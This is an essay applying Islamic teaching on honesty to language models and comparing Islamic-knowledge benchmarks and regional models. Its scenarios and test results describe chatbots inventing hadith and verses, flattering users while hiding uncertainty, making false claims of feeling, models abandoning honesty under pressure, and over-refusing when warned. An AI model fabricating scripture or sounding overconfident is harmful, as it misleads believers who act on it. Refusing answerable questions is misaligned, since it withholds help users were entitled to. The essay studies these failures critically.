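Islamic teaching on honesty, like Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling on chatbots, puts duties on the listener as well as the speaker, because someone who carelessly repeats a false report shares the blame for it. Medieval scholars developed this teaching in unusual detail, since they had to decide which of many thousands of reports about the Prophet were genuine. Much of it applies fairly directly to language models, which produce fluent statements whose origin is often hard to trace.

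### Truthfulness, verification and hidden defects

*Sidq* is truthfulness in speech, intention and conduct, and its opposite is *kidhb*, or lying. Al-Ghazali divided sidq into six levels, one of which is conduct that matches a person's inner state. A man who acts humble without feeling it falls short of sidq, although he has said nothing false.

Tabayyun is the duty to verify a report before acting on it or passing it on. It comes from Quran 49:6, which tells believers to check news that a sinful person brings, so that they do not harm people out of ignorance and later regret it. According to the traditional account, an alms collector falsely reported that a tribe had refused to pay, and the Muslims nearly attacked it. In *Sahih Muslim 5*, a hadith from the ninth-century collection of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, the Prophet taught that repeating everything one hears is enough to make a man a liar.

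*Tadlis* means concealing a defect in a sale. In the standard example, a seller leaves a goat unmilked for days so that its udder swells and the buyer overestimates its yield. The buyer can return the goat even if the seller said nothing. Hadith scholars borrowed the term to describe a transmitter hiding a weak or missing link in his sources.

### Naming the transmitters

A hadith has two parts, the text and the *isnad*, which is the chain of named people who passed the text on. *Fabricating Holiness* (2025), a study of religious misinformation on Arabic social media, lists four grades that scholars give to hadith, mainly by examining the chain:

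- **Authentic:** strong evidence links the report to the Prophet.
- **Good:** the evidence is weaker but acceptable.
- **Weak:** there is no acceptable evidence.
- **Fabricated:** strong evidence shows that the report does not come from him.

A hadith receives the top grade only if each transmitter received it from the one before and was both upright and precise. Scholars also check that it doesn't contradict more reliable reports and has no hidden flaw. Precision is a separate condition because good people make mistakes. In *Sahih Muslim Introduction 40*, an early critic complains that the pious are never more false than when they transmit hadith, and Muslim, the compiler, explains that they do not intend to lie.

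In a report on the hadith website Tohed, Ibn Sirin, a scholar who died in 729, recalled that Muslims began asking for transmitters' names only after civil strife divided the community. A later scholar, Ibn al-Mubarak, called the chain of transmitters part of the religion because without it anyone could say whatever he wanted (*Sahih Muslim Introduction 32*).

Inventing a hadith is worse than an ordinary lie. The Prophet warned in *Sahih Muslim 4 a* that a lie about him is not like a lie about anyone else, and that whoever tells one intentionally will go to hell. The severity makes sense because a false hadith can affect far more people than an ordinary lie, changing how millions pray, marry or divide an estate. Some hadith critics would never accept a report from a man who had knowingly invented a hadith, even after he repented.

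### Can a machine lie?

*Kizb Tanımı ve İlgili Kavramlar* (Ay and Marulcu, 2024), a Turkish study of kidhb (lying or falsehood), sets out three classical definitions of the term. Most scholars defined kidhb as a statement that does not match the facts. Al-Nazzam, a theologian of the rationalist Mu'tazili school who died in 845, defined it as a statement that does not match the speaker's own belief. Al-Jahiz, who died in 869, counted a statement as kidhb only if it matched neither the facts nor the speaker's belief.

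| Definition | Honest mistake | True statement that the speaker disbelieves | False statement that the speaker disbelieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Kidhb | Truth | Kidhb |
| Al-Nazzam | Truth | Kidhb | Kidhb |
| Al-Jahiz | Neither | Neither | Kidhb |

A well-known hadith seems to favour al-Nazzam. The Prophet once ended a prayer early, and a companion nicknamed Dhu al-Yadayn asked whether God had shortened the prayer or the Prophet had forgotten. The Prophet replied that neither had happened, then learned that he had stopped early. By the majority's definition, his reply looks like kidhb, which Muslims could not accept of a prophet. One classical answer is that he meant "as far as I know", and that this was true. Ay and Marulcu side with the majority.

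The majority did not think that every false statement is a sin. Al-Nawawi noted that the Prophet's warning would not need the word "intentionally" if all kidhb (falsehood) were deliberate. Ay and Marulcu therefore treat an honest mistake as kidhb only in outward form. In *إطلاق الكذب على الخطأ وأثره في الحكم على الرواة*, an Al-Azhar study of how scholars used kidhb for mistakes, Fadel (2019) warns that modern readers may think an early critic was accusing a transmitter of fabrication when he only meant that the man was wrong.

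Popular Muslim guidance today is closer to ordinary English usage. SeekersGuidance's *What Is Considered a Lie?* defines a lie in speech as knowingly and intentionally affirming something contrary to reality, and IslamWeb's *Lying* (2018) also requires an intention to mislead. A Muslim user who reads these sites would probably call a chatbot's invented hadith an error. Most classical scholars could call it kidhb without accusing anyone of sin.

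The majority's definition is the easiest for developers to apply. They can compare a model's statements with the facts and reduce the number of false ones without settling whether the model has intentions. A disclaimer under the chat window, such as "AI can make mistakes", is an attempt to add "as far as I know" to every answer. But when an answer states without qualification that al-Bukhari, the most respected Sunni hadith collector, reported a saying, the disclaimer is a poor substitute for putting those words in the answer.

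To apply al-Nazzam's definition, developers need to find out what a model treats as true. Even if a model has no beliefs, researchers can study something that works like belief. Without that substitute, a literal reader could say that nothing the model outputs matches its belief, so even "the sky is above us" would be kidhb, which is absurd. In MASK, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, researchers ask a model a neutral question, then give it a reason to answer differently, such as a job as a company's publicist. Larger models were more factually accurate, but they were not more honest under this pressure.

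A religious chatbot's statements need to match both the facts and what the model treats as true. Al-Nazzam's test requires only the second, so a model trained on a book of forged hadith could repeat the forgeries and still count as truthful. The majority's test requires only the first, so a model could pass it by happening to be right while contradicting what it treated as true, but users would have no good reason to trust its next answer.

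Al-Jahiz's definition is the most lenient for developers because it excludes every honest error, but it does not absolve the people who build and use AI of all responsibility. Muslim argued that a scholar who passes on reports from a transmitter he knows is unreliable, without saying so, sins and deceives ordinary Muslims. By the same reasoning, a company whose own tests show that its model invents hadith should publish the results. Users have duties too. IslamContent, a hadith commentary site, explains that anyone who relates a hadith he thinks is probably false shares in the lie. A user who knows only that chatbots are occasionally wrong falls below that threshold, but tabayyun still requires him to check the answer before forwarding it.

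### A chatbot invents a hadith

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a hadith about sheltering refugees. The chatbot writes a moving sentence and attributes it to al-Bukhari, whose collection contains nothing like it. The student then reads the sentence out at Friday prayers.

Sheltering refugees is good, but that does not make it harmless to attribute the advice falsely to the Prophet. Ibn al-Mubarak applied this principle in a case that the hadith compiler Muslim records. When asked about a hadith that recommends praying and fasting on behalf of one's parents, he traced its chain of transmission to a man who had lived too late to hear the Prophet, and compared the gap to a desert in which riding animals die. He added that nobody disputes the value of giving charity for one's parents. A teaching can therefore be sound without being a saying of the Prophet, and a chatbot that recommends sheltering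 refugees in its own words does nothing wrong.

*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier tests on inheritance law in which some models, particularly open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that other faults were much more common than invention: hadith without a book or number, opinions attributed to unnamed "scholars", and disputed rulings presented as settled. A missing reference, which a secular fact-checker might treat as untidy, is a serious defect to a hadith scholar because nobody can grade a report without knowing where it came from.

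Under the classical rules, a language model could not be a link in a chain of transmission, however accurate it became. A transmitter must be upright, which means keeping religious duties that a machine does not have. The closest classical practice is *wijada*, in which a scholar finds a text in a book and says so without claiming to have heard it from a teacher. A chatbot could do something similar by copying hadith from a digitised collection and giving the book, number and grade. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends exact quotation and attribution, with authentic, good and weak reports separated. A developer can enforce part of this outside the model by blocking any quotation that does not match the collection.

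In Malaysia, Raja Muhammad Ariff and Md Yusoff interviewed six academics in Islamic higher education for *Ethical Challenges and Islamic Professional Standards of Human-AI Interaction*. The academics considered it a violation of honesty and amanah when students copied AI answers or AI tools invented references. The recommended standards include compulsory tabayyun, strict checking of sources, and openness about AI use. Raja Muhammad Ariff and Md Yusoff concede that checking everything without automated tools may take too long. Six interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but these specialists applied the classical terms to AI with little difficulty.

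### A companion app says it missed its user

A widower opens a companion app after three days away, and it greets him with "I missed you." The greeting is a factual claim, so it can be kidhb, unlike a command such as "Tell me about your day." In a typical chat app, the model computes nothing between messages, so no process that could have missed him was running during those three days, whether or not machines can have feelings. The greeting is therefore false on the majority's definition.

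The company could reply that the greeting is a figure of speech. Classical scholars of rhetoric distinguished metaphor from lying by asking whether the speaker gives a clue that the words are not literal. When a poet calls a brave man a lion, listeners know he does not mean the animal. An adult who sets up a role-play with a chatbot also has plenty of clues, but a lonely man who has talked to the app every night for a year may no longer notice them. The company can tell from his messages whether he does.

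The better objection to the greeting is based on tadlis. If the company trained the model to say "I missed you" to get users to renew their subscriptions, it is selling friendship while hiding that nobody is there. The company then intends to deceive users, even if the model does not.

People can deceive without words. Fadel counts false impressions given by gesture or silence as lies, so a man who says nothing while someone else takes the blame for his crime has lied. Ay and Marulcu confine kidhb to speech but recognise a related wrong, *zur*, which can also occur in conduct. On either account, a human photograph beside a chatbot's name could be deceptive even if every sentence in the chat were true.

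### A model hides its uncertainty

A woman asks a chatbot whether she has divided her late father's estate correctly. The model's best guess is yes, with perhaps a 55 per cent chance of being right. Because people tend to rate confident and agreeable answers highly, it learned during training to reply, "Yes, that's exactly right."

The Prophet once put his hand into a heap of grain and found it wet underneath. The seller blamed the rain, and the Prophet asked why he had not put the wet grain on top, where people could see it. The chatbot's answer has the same fault even if the division is correct, because the woman would have consulted a specialist if she had known how uncertain the answer was.

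Ay and Marulcu distinguish *kidhb*, or falsehood, from *khars*, an estimate, because words such as "probably" or "in my opinion" do not claim certainty. Saying "I think" can therefore be enough to avoid *kidhb*. Scholars also admired restraint. Malik ibn Anas, the founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, reportedly answered "I don't know" to 32 of 48 questions at one sitting.

Restraint can also withhold correct answers, however. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions. It is confident about 80 and would get 78 of those right. It is unsure about the other 20 and would get 10 right. If it answers everything in the same tone, users receive 12 errors and can't tell which they are. If it declines the 20 doubtful questions, users receive only 2 errors but lose 10 correct answers. Answering those 20 with a clear warning preserves most of the benefit, as long as the chatbot doesn't attach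 the same warning to the other 80.

### A falsehood to reconcile a couple

A husband and wife share a household assistant. After a quarrel, she asks it whether he has said he is sorry. He hasn't, but a "yes" might end the quarrel.

Islamic texts allow this lie more readily than the others. Amrayn's *The Prohibition Of Lying, And What Is Permitted Thereof* gives the main hadith, from Muslim's collection, which says that someone who reconciles people by saying or conveying something good is not a liar. Ibn Shihab, one of its transmitters, added that he had heard of exemptions in only three cases: war, reconciliation, and what husbands and wives say to each other. This version attributes the list to Ibn Shihab, but others attribute it to the Prophet.

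Jurists limited the permission in several ways:

- **Ambiguity only:** al-Tabari and others thought that the texts allow wording with a true second meaning, not a plain falsehood.
- **No loss of rights:** al-Nawawi allowed spouses to exaggerate their affection, but not to cheat each other of anything owed.
- **Necessity:** al-Ghazali forbade lying whenever the truth could achieve the same good end.
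- **Shia law:** according to WikiShia, an online encyclopedia, Shia jurists allow lying in war or to save a life but reject lying to one's wife, despite hadith that permit false promises to her.

Al-Ghazali's condition settles most versions of the case. If the husband has asked the assistant how to cook his wife's favourite meal, it could tell her so, unless he had asked it to keep this secret. A jurist would have to decide whether the assistant may lie only if it had nothing good and true that it could tell her.

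Even then, a permission for human mediators may not extend to a machine. An uncle who tells the lie knows the couple, can judge whether they should be reconciled, and answers for it if he is wrong. An assistant might unknowingly help a violent man win back his wife. Assistants are also used in many homes, and once people learn that they invent apologies, even a true report of an apology loses its value in all of those homes.

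The husband could instead ask the assistant to write a message for him to send, saying he had regretted the quarrel all day. He would then be the one speaking to his wife, so a jurist would ask whether his lie fell within the exemption for spouses. The assistant would be helping him with it, like a friend who drafts a letter.

### Machine output as evidence

A believer can often accept a probable judgement, but a court may need proof. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist at the University of Washington Bothell, examines this problem in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*. AI systems can now estimate from brain recordings whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, and researchers are evaluating them for use in confirming brain death. In Ahmad's example, a system gives an 87 per cent probability that the brain has irreversibly stopped working as a whole and a 13 per cent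 probability that some activity remains.

Islamic law distinguishes degrees of certainty. *Yaqin* is knowledge without doubt. *Zann ghalib*, or dominant probability, is enough for most legal purposes. *Shakk* is doubt, which blocks action, and *wahm* is conjecture, which has no legal effect. Facts with grave consequences, such as a death, a crime or the end of a marriage, require *bayyinah*, or clear proof, which classical jurists usually understood as the testimony of qualified witnesses.

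Ahmad places the AI score above doubt but below bayyinah (clear evidence). The score cannot provide yaqin (certainty) because it is a probability, because measuring a brain cannot show whether the soul has departed, and because developers trained the systems mostly on European and North American patients. It ranks above doubt because other researchers can reproduce it and check it against established tests.

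Jurists faced a similar problem with DNA tests, which can establish paternity with near certainty, while classical law relied on marriage, acknowledgement and witnesses. In 2002 a council of the Muslim World League accepted DNA testing to support these methods but not replace them, and Malaysia's National Fatwa Council also restricted its role in 2012. Some jurists follow the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Qayyim, who defined *bayyinah* (proof) broadly as anything that reveals the truth. Others admit DNA only as *qarina*, or circumstantial evidence. Jurists also set conditions for testing, such as authorised laboratories and repeated analyses.

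Ahmad's proposed doctrine for machine outputs, "computational bayyina", would include compulsory adjustments for caution, but he does not say what probability would be sufficient. Where a life is at stake, Islamic law requires the more protective conclusion. If a 13 per cent chance of remaining activity prevents doctors from declaring death, Ahmad needs to specify whether a 1 per cent chance would as well.

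Ahmad also observes that a hospital may have to justify itself if a number is recorded, but not if a doctor has only a vague impression. This could tempt hospitals to buy systems that show only a verdict. Hiding the 13 per cent would be tadlis, so any workable doctrine would have to require its disclosure.

A chatbot's answer is usually weaker evidence than Ahmad's score, because nobody has measured how often answers of that kind are wrong. This weakness matters less in everyday religious practice, where dominant probability is enough. Muslims already rely on phone apps for prayer times, for example. A religious court could reasonably use a chatbot to find earlier judgments, which the judge can then read, but not to establish that a husband pronounced a divorce.

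### What a developer would have to train for

*JaleesBench* (2026), which tests AI assistants as spiritual companions, includes an instruction that turns several of these concepts into an alignment target. Under this instruction, the assistant must never invent or misattribute a verse or hadith, must say when it is unsure of a text, and must refer disputed questions to a qualified scholar.

Instructing a model to admit when it doesn't know may not be enough if training has rewarded guessing. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With no penalty, it should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. A penalty of 1 sets the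 threshold at 50 per cent, and a penalty of 99 sets it at 99 per cent. A developer could use the small penalty for football scores and the large one for scripture, which would reflect the Prophet's warning that a lie about him is worse than other lies.

Someone also has to decide which answers are correct. The review *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (2026) warns against treating any single paper as the view of Islamic scholars and favours having experts check a system's output.

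Two leading American developers publish standards for their models' honesty. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in December 2025.

| Behaviour | Islamic basis | Anthropic and OpenAI | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never fabricate | Kidhb, and the special gravity of false hadith | Both tell models not to deceive users | Neither has a stricter rule for scripture |
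| Cite sources | Isnad | Both want models to be open about the basis for their answers | A hadith without a source fails for Islamic scholars even if its teaching is sound |
| Abstain or hedge when unsure | Tadlis, and the tradition of saying "I don't know" | Both want models to express uncertainty | Small, though the companies worry more about excessive caution |
| Disclose being a machine | Sidq in conduct, and tadlis | Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Tadlis suggests disclosure before anyone asks, like Indonesia's labelling duty for online shops |
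| Tell a kind lie | Permitted in a few cases, within limits | Anthropic rules out white lies; OpenAI rules out lying by default but lets users ask for it | Anthropic is stricter than many jurists |

Anthropic's basic rule, that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, is close to al-Nazzam's definition. Anthropic adds that Claude's confidence should match the evidence, which rules out some of the statements that would be false under the majority's definition. Both companies also let a model explain a religion's teachings from within that religion, so a chatbot can describe what Muslims believe about the afterlife without asserting that it is true.

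The disagreement over permitted lies is sharpest when a life is at risk. IslamContent's *The Malice of Lying* holds that it is justified to lie to a would-be murderer about where his victim is hiding, and contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view. Al-Ghazali went further and made the lie obligatory if nothing else would save an innocent person. Anthropic stops just short of an absolute ban on lying. It reasons that, because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems right in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

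A model can usually avoid the choice by declining to answer, but a refusal sometimes reveals the answer. Suppose a violent man picks up his wife's phone and asks her assistant whether she has been looking for a shelter. If the assistant normally answers such questions, he can infer from a refusal that she has. Al-Ghazali would have the assistant say no. To keep the ban on lying, a developer would have to design the assistant from the start to refuse every question about a user's past searches, including harmless ones.

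## Putting Islamic and regional values into language models

A developer who accepts a standard such as "never misquote scripture" still has to get a model to follow it. Developers do this indirectly, mainly through the text the model learns from and the answers that training rewards, because a model has no list of values they can edit. They then add instructions and filters. Each step involves decisions that the standard doesn't settle.

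### From a value to an answer

Official texts in both Malaysia and Indonesia support respect for religion in some form, but a chatbot could show that respect in different ways. For example, an Indonesian student might ask whether Ahmadis are Muslims. Members of the Ahmadiyya movement, which began in British India in 1889, say they are. MUI has declared them outside Islam, and in 2008 the Indonesian government ordered them to stop spreading their teaching. The chatbot could respect religion by following MUI, by describing how Ahmadis see themselves, or by avoiding the subject.

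The first decision is which text to train on. A model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. If the Indonesian part consists mostly of news and official statements, "Ahmadiyah" will often appear near *sesat* (deviant), and the model will learn to connect them. A developer could delete every page containing *sesat*, but this would also remove Ahmadis' accounts of attacks on them. Most regional developers have little control at this stage because they start from a model that a larger company has already trained.

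Next, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and often on pairs of answers with the better one marked. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes an Islamic dataset with about 25,000 examples and 5,000 such pairs. For the student's question, someone would have to choose between "No, MUI has ruled that they are not" and "They consider themselves Muslims, but MUI and most Sunni scholars disagree." The pair records which answer was chosen but not why, so the model might learn only that people prefer shorter answers.

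Some developers write the reason as a principle for a judging model to apply, as in Constitutional AI. The principle "Do not insult any religion" would allow either answer about the Ahmadis, while "do not contradict the country's religious authorities" would favour the first. Outsiders can read a principle and object to it, which is much harder with 5,000 marked pairs. But if the principle is only "respect religion", its interpretation depends on what the judging model learned in its own training.

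The company running a chatbot can also add system instructions, which the model reads before each conversation. These are easy to change, so one model could follow MUI in a religious app and describe the dispute neutrally in a school app. Users usually can't see them, but the makers of the Islamic assistant described in *Ansari* (2026), which draws lessons from 140,000 conversations, have published theirs.

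Finally, an output filter can block an answer before the student sees it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that models often failed to separate sensitive content from content that was clearly safe or clearly harmful. It also found that a single fixed cut-off for blocking gave poor results. A filter strict enough to stop abuse might also block a history lesson about the Ahmadis.

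A company that promises to respect religion could therefore build a chatbot with any of the three behaviours. A regulator would have to ask the chatbot about the Ahmadis to find out which one the company chose.

### Four regional systems

AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Its paper *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the programme adapted two open models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. The programme trained the smaller model on a further 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger one on 33.5 billion, covering regional languages, translation, reasoning and code. In this mixture, translations between Javanese and English had an eighth of the weight of those between Indonesian and English. The mixture included no dedicated Filipino text, although the later fine-tuning included some.

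During fine-tuning, the SEA-LION model generated answers and was trained to match, token by token, what a stronger teacher model would have generated. The teacher was another NVIDIA model. AI Singapore also used examples in regional languages, then merged the results with NVIDIA's own models. SEA-LION's answers about the Ahmadis may therefore reflect an American company's idea of a good answer more than any Indonesian's. AI Singapore presents the models as better at the region's languages and cultures, and doesn't claim to have aligned them with a religion or national creed.

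The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Indonesia's Sahabat-AI in November 2024, and one of its first models was built on an earlier SEA-LION model. In Malaysia, YTL AI Labs, part of the YTL conglomerate, launched ILMU in August 2025. The companies promoted both mainly as national models that understand local languages, emphasizing skill and ownership more than values.

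The Malaysian company Zetrix AI, formerly MY E.G. Services, makes a much stronger claim for its model NurAI. Zetrix's *Malaysia Builds the World's First Shariah-Aligned AI* describes a model guided by a Shariah Supervisory Board for uses such as Islamic finance, halal certification and inheritance. At the launch on 12 August 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Ahmad Zahid Hamidi said its developers had based it entirely on Islamic values, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application* (2025). He contrasted it with Western systems that quote unreliable sources on Islamic belief.

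The word "entirely" is hard to accept. Salaam Gateway's *Malaysia's Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model* reports that Zetrix built NurAI on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with help from Chinese researchers. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot has responded to questions about Xinjiang by avoiding them or repeating the government's position. Zetrix may have trained this behavior out of NurAI, but a Muslim user would have good reason to ask it about the Uyghurs before trusting it on religion.

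NurAI also favors the Shafi'i school of law, at least at first. The company planned to begin in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei, which are mainly Shafi'i, and to add other schools later, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Zetrix AI to promote use of NurAI to global Muslim population*. General guidance would be free, but users would pay for extras such as an inheritance calculator and advice on medical ethics, TechNode Global reported.

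Zetrix lists JAKIM, MUI, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and Al-Azhar as partners in shaping future frameworks for shariah-aligned AI, but this doesn't mean that any of them has approved NurAI's answers. The firmest link is a letter of intent with the Malaysian government, signed in front of Anwar on 13 September 2025, according to the company release *Malaysia and Zetrix AI Partner to Build Global Standards* (PR Newswire, 2025). According to TechNode Global, the letter proposes that JAKIM and Zetrix work together on certification standards, promote them abroad and open an official JAKIM channel on NurAI. If all of this happened, JAKIM would be helping to set the standard for a product that hosts its own official channel, so another body should test the product.

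In June 2026, *Zetrix AI sasar pacu ekosistem rantaian blok, kecerdasan buatan negara* (Zulkifli, 2026) reported that Zetrix was still committed to combining AI with blockchain. A score from an outside tester would be better evidence, but the largest recent comparison of models' Islamic knowledge, *IslamicMMLU*, covered 26 models in early 2026 and included none of these four systems.

### Quoting the Quran and hadith

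Islamic ethics treats a false hadith as more serious than an ordinary error, so misquotation is an obvious thing to measure. For a research competition described in *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked each of six small models 251 Arabic questions and told them to cite the Quran and hadith. Specialists in Islamic studies then marked every quotation in the 1,506 answers.

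| Model | Verses quoted correctly | Hadith quoted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Arabia) | 84% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned in Qatar, with source lookup | 82% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned in Qatar | 65% | 38% |
| Jais 13B (United Arab Emirates) | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B (China) | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (United States) | 5% | 1% |

Llama produced 564 hadith, about three of which were correct. The Qatari model did much better when it could look up sources, but more than a third of its hadith were still wrong. All six models did worse on hadith than on Quranic verses, probably because the Quran is one short, fixed text and the hadith collections are much larger and more varied.

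Competing teams then built systems to catch the mistakes, as an output filter would. The best one judged 90 per cent of quotations correctly, compared with 70 per cent for a system that assumed every quotation was right. Correcting the mistakes was much harder. The best team scored 68.2 per cent, barely above the 67.5 per cent a system would score by declaring every mistake beyond repair. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent false quotations while the model is writing.

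A filter could also leave uncertain cases undecided. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin compare seven model outputs on each quotation and give no verdict when the outputs disagree too much. A human would then have to check those quotations, or the chatbot could leave them out.

Large models have improved greatly since then, at least on multiple-choice questions. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in January and February 2026 on 10,013 questions about the Quran, hadith and Islamic law. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.8 per cent and scored 99.3 per cent on the Quran questions. GPT-3.5, an old model included for comparison, averaged 39.8 per cent. All the Arabic-focused models scored below the leading general ones, so a model's regional label is poor evidence that it knows Islam well.

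These scores don't measure how often Gemini would misquote a verse in conversation, because it only had to pick the right one from four options. Judging whether hadith are authentic remained harder, and Gemini scored 82.9 per cent. Even that figure may overstate its ability, because Abdelaal and colleagues used lines from Arabic poems for the "fabricated" category, and these are presumably easier to spot than a skilful forgery.

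A chatbot can also give the right ruling but cite the wrong verse number or scholar. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), another competition, particularly targeted this error in its Islamic questions. An ordinary accuracy score would miss it, but a user might repeat the false citation in a sermon.

### Admitting ignorance on Islamic law

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know the rulings of particular schools of Islamic law and when to decline to answer. Its benchmark, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mostly about worship, in Arabic and English. Each question has a separate answer for the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, which makes 960 items across the two languages.

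GPT-4o, the best of six models, was fully correct on 46 per cent of the English items and 28 per cent of the Arabic ones. In English it did better on Hanafi rulings (56 per cent) than on Shafi'i ones (41 per cent), possibly because Hanafi material is more common online. A buyer in Malaysia, where the Shafi'i school predominates, could not have seen this gap from a single average.

Atif and colleagues then told three models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and warned them that they would go to jail for a mistake. The test had 48 items in each language. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 per cent of the time and was wrong on 1 per cent. In English, it declined 20 per cent of the time and was wrong on 40 per cent. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45 per cent wrong.

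These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better. The result should still concern anyone who relies on system instructions, because a company that tested only in Arabic would have thought its chatbot extremely cautious. The caution also meant fewer correct answers, since without the warning Gemini had given fully or partly correct answers to 77 per cent of the complete Arabic set.

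*IslamicLegalBench* covers harder material, with 718 items from 38 legal texts. GPT-5 did best of the nine models tested, with 67.65 per cent of answers correct and 21.25 per cent counted as hallucination (which here includes any wholly wrong answer). The benchmark also includes 51 questions that contain a deliberate mistake, such as asking for the eight conditions of a type of sale when the cited jurist required six. A believer who has misremembered a rule is likely to ask this kind of question. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent of these mistakes, and the worst accepted 86 per cent.

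A model that is better at quoting verses isn't always better at Islamic law. ALLaM quoted verses more accurately than the other models in Mubarak and colleagues' test, but in *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh* it consistently did worse than GPT-4 on questions of Maliki law.

### Testing values and cultural bias

A language model can state a ruling correctly and still give advice that doesn't fit Islamic ethics. *Building Domain-Specific LLMs Faithful To The Islamic Worldview* (2023) asked whether developers could build models whose advice does fit, and how to measure this. *IslamTrust*, a more recent attempt to measure it, has 406 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, misconceptions and everyday decisions, according to *IslamTrust Project Presented at MusIML Workshop Co-located With NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a notice from ELTE, the Budapest university where some of its makers work.

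The best Arabic-focused model agreed with the approved answers 66.5 per cent of the time, scoring 71.4 per cent in Arabic and 61.6 per cent in English. But in FiqhQA, every model did worse in Arabic. The two benchmarks tested different models on different questions, so neither result shows which language is safer in general. Neither benchmark has questions in Malay or Indonesian.

SEA-HELM, a regional benchmark that AI Singapore runs, does cover both languages, along with Burmese, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers help plan and write its tests. In the current version, each model answers every question eight times. In one Filipino test, the model writes its own response to a social situation, and an AI judge marks it against set criteria.

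On this benchmark, the larger SEA-LION v4.8 scored 63.4, up from 49.3 for the NVIDIA model it is based on. In Indonesian, however, its cultural score rose from 48.8 to 67.9 while its safety score, which measures whether it can recognise culturally inappropriate prompts and replies, fell from 55.2 to 49.3. Both scores rose in Malay. AI Singapore acknowledges that the trade-offs between culture and safety vary by language. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that learns more about a culture will also get better at recognising what offends people in it.

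Scores from the original *SEA-HELM* (2025) are not comparable with the newer ones because the newer test is harder and broader. On the original, which had five languages, a much smaller SEA-LION model averaged 63.2, almost the same as the new model's score on the newer test. The similar scores don't mean that AI Singapore made no progress.

Singapore's government has also funded a search for bias that doesn't start from fixed questions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make AI systems misbehave, held in late 2024 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. It covered ten languages and nine Asia-Pacific countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia. Testers worked from a shared classification of cultural biases, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

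This method can find insults that nobody in Singapore or California would have thought to test for, but it can't show how often ordinary users encounter them, because the testers were trying to provoke insults. The exercise has since supplied data for new benchmarks. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), an international safety benchmark, also argues for having regional experts look for harms that Western testers overlook.

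### Who writes the answer key?

Tests of quotations are graded against the text of the Quran or a hadith collection, but the correct answers in tests of law and ethics depend on which authorities each benchmark's makers chose.

| Benchmark | Source of the approved answers | Schools covered | Treatment of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiqhQA | A Kuwaiti legal encyclopedia; GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and people checked them | Four Sunni | A separate answer for each school |
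| IslamicLegalBench | 38 legal texts, from which one expert took the answers | Four main Sunni, Zahiri and two Shia | The answer follows the cited text |
| IslamicMMLU (law) | One encyclopedia of the four schools; AI models extracted the rulings | Four Sunni | Most questions have one answer; 800 accept any of four |
| IslamTrust | Mainly two question-and-answer websites | Sunni | Limited to points of supposed consensus |

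The IslamTrust answer key is the most open to dispute. *Dataset Card for IslamTrust* (Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues, 2025) lists IslamQA.info and IslamQA.org as the main sources. IslamQA.info was founded by a Salafi scholar based in Saudi Arabia, and it rejects celebrating the Prophet's birthday as an innovation. The birthday is a public holiday in Malaysia and Indonesia, and JAKIM organises events for it. A benchmark that took its answer from that site would mark a chatbot wrong for agreeing with JAKIM. IslamTrust is restricted to matters of consensus, which should exclude this question, but someone still had to decide which matters qualified.

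The people who check an answer key also affect it. Atif and colleagues knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries, so errors in the other schools' answers may remain. For IslamicMMLU, a professor at Al-Azhar reviewed 213 of the law questions and approved 207. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were among the models used to extract the rulings for the law questions, and both were later among the models tested. This might have helped OpenAI's models, though Google's took the top three places.

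IslamicMMLU addresses disagreement among schools of Islamic law with 800 open questions. Each asks for a ruling without naming a school and offers four valid answers, each from a different school. A model with no preference should choose each school about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came close.

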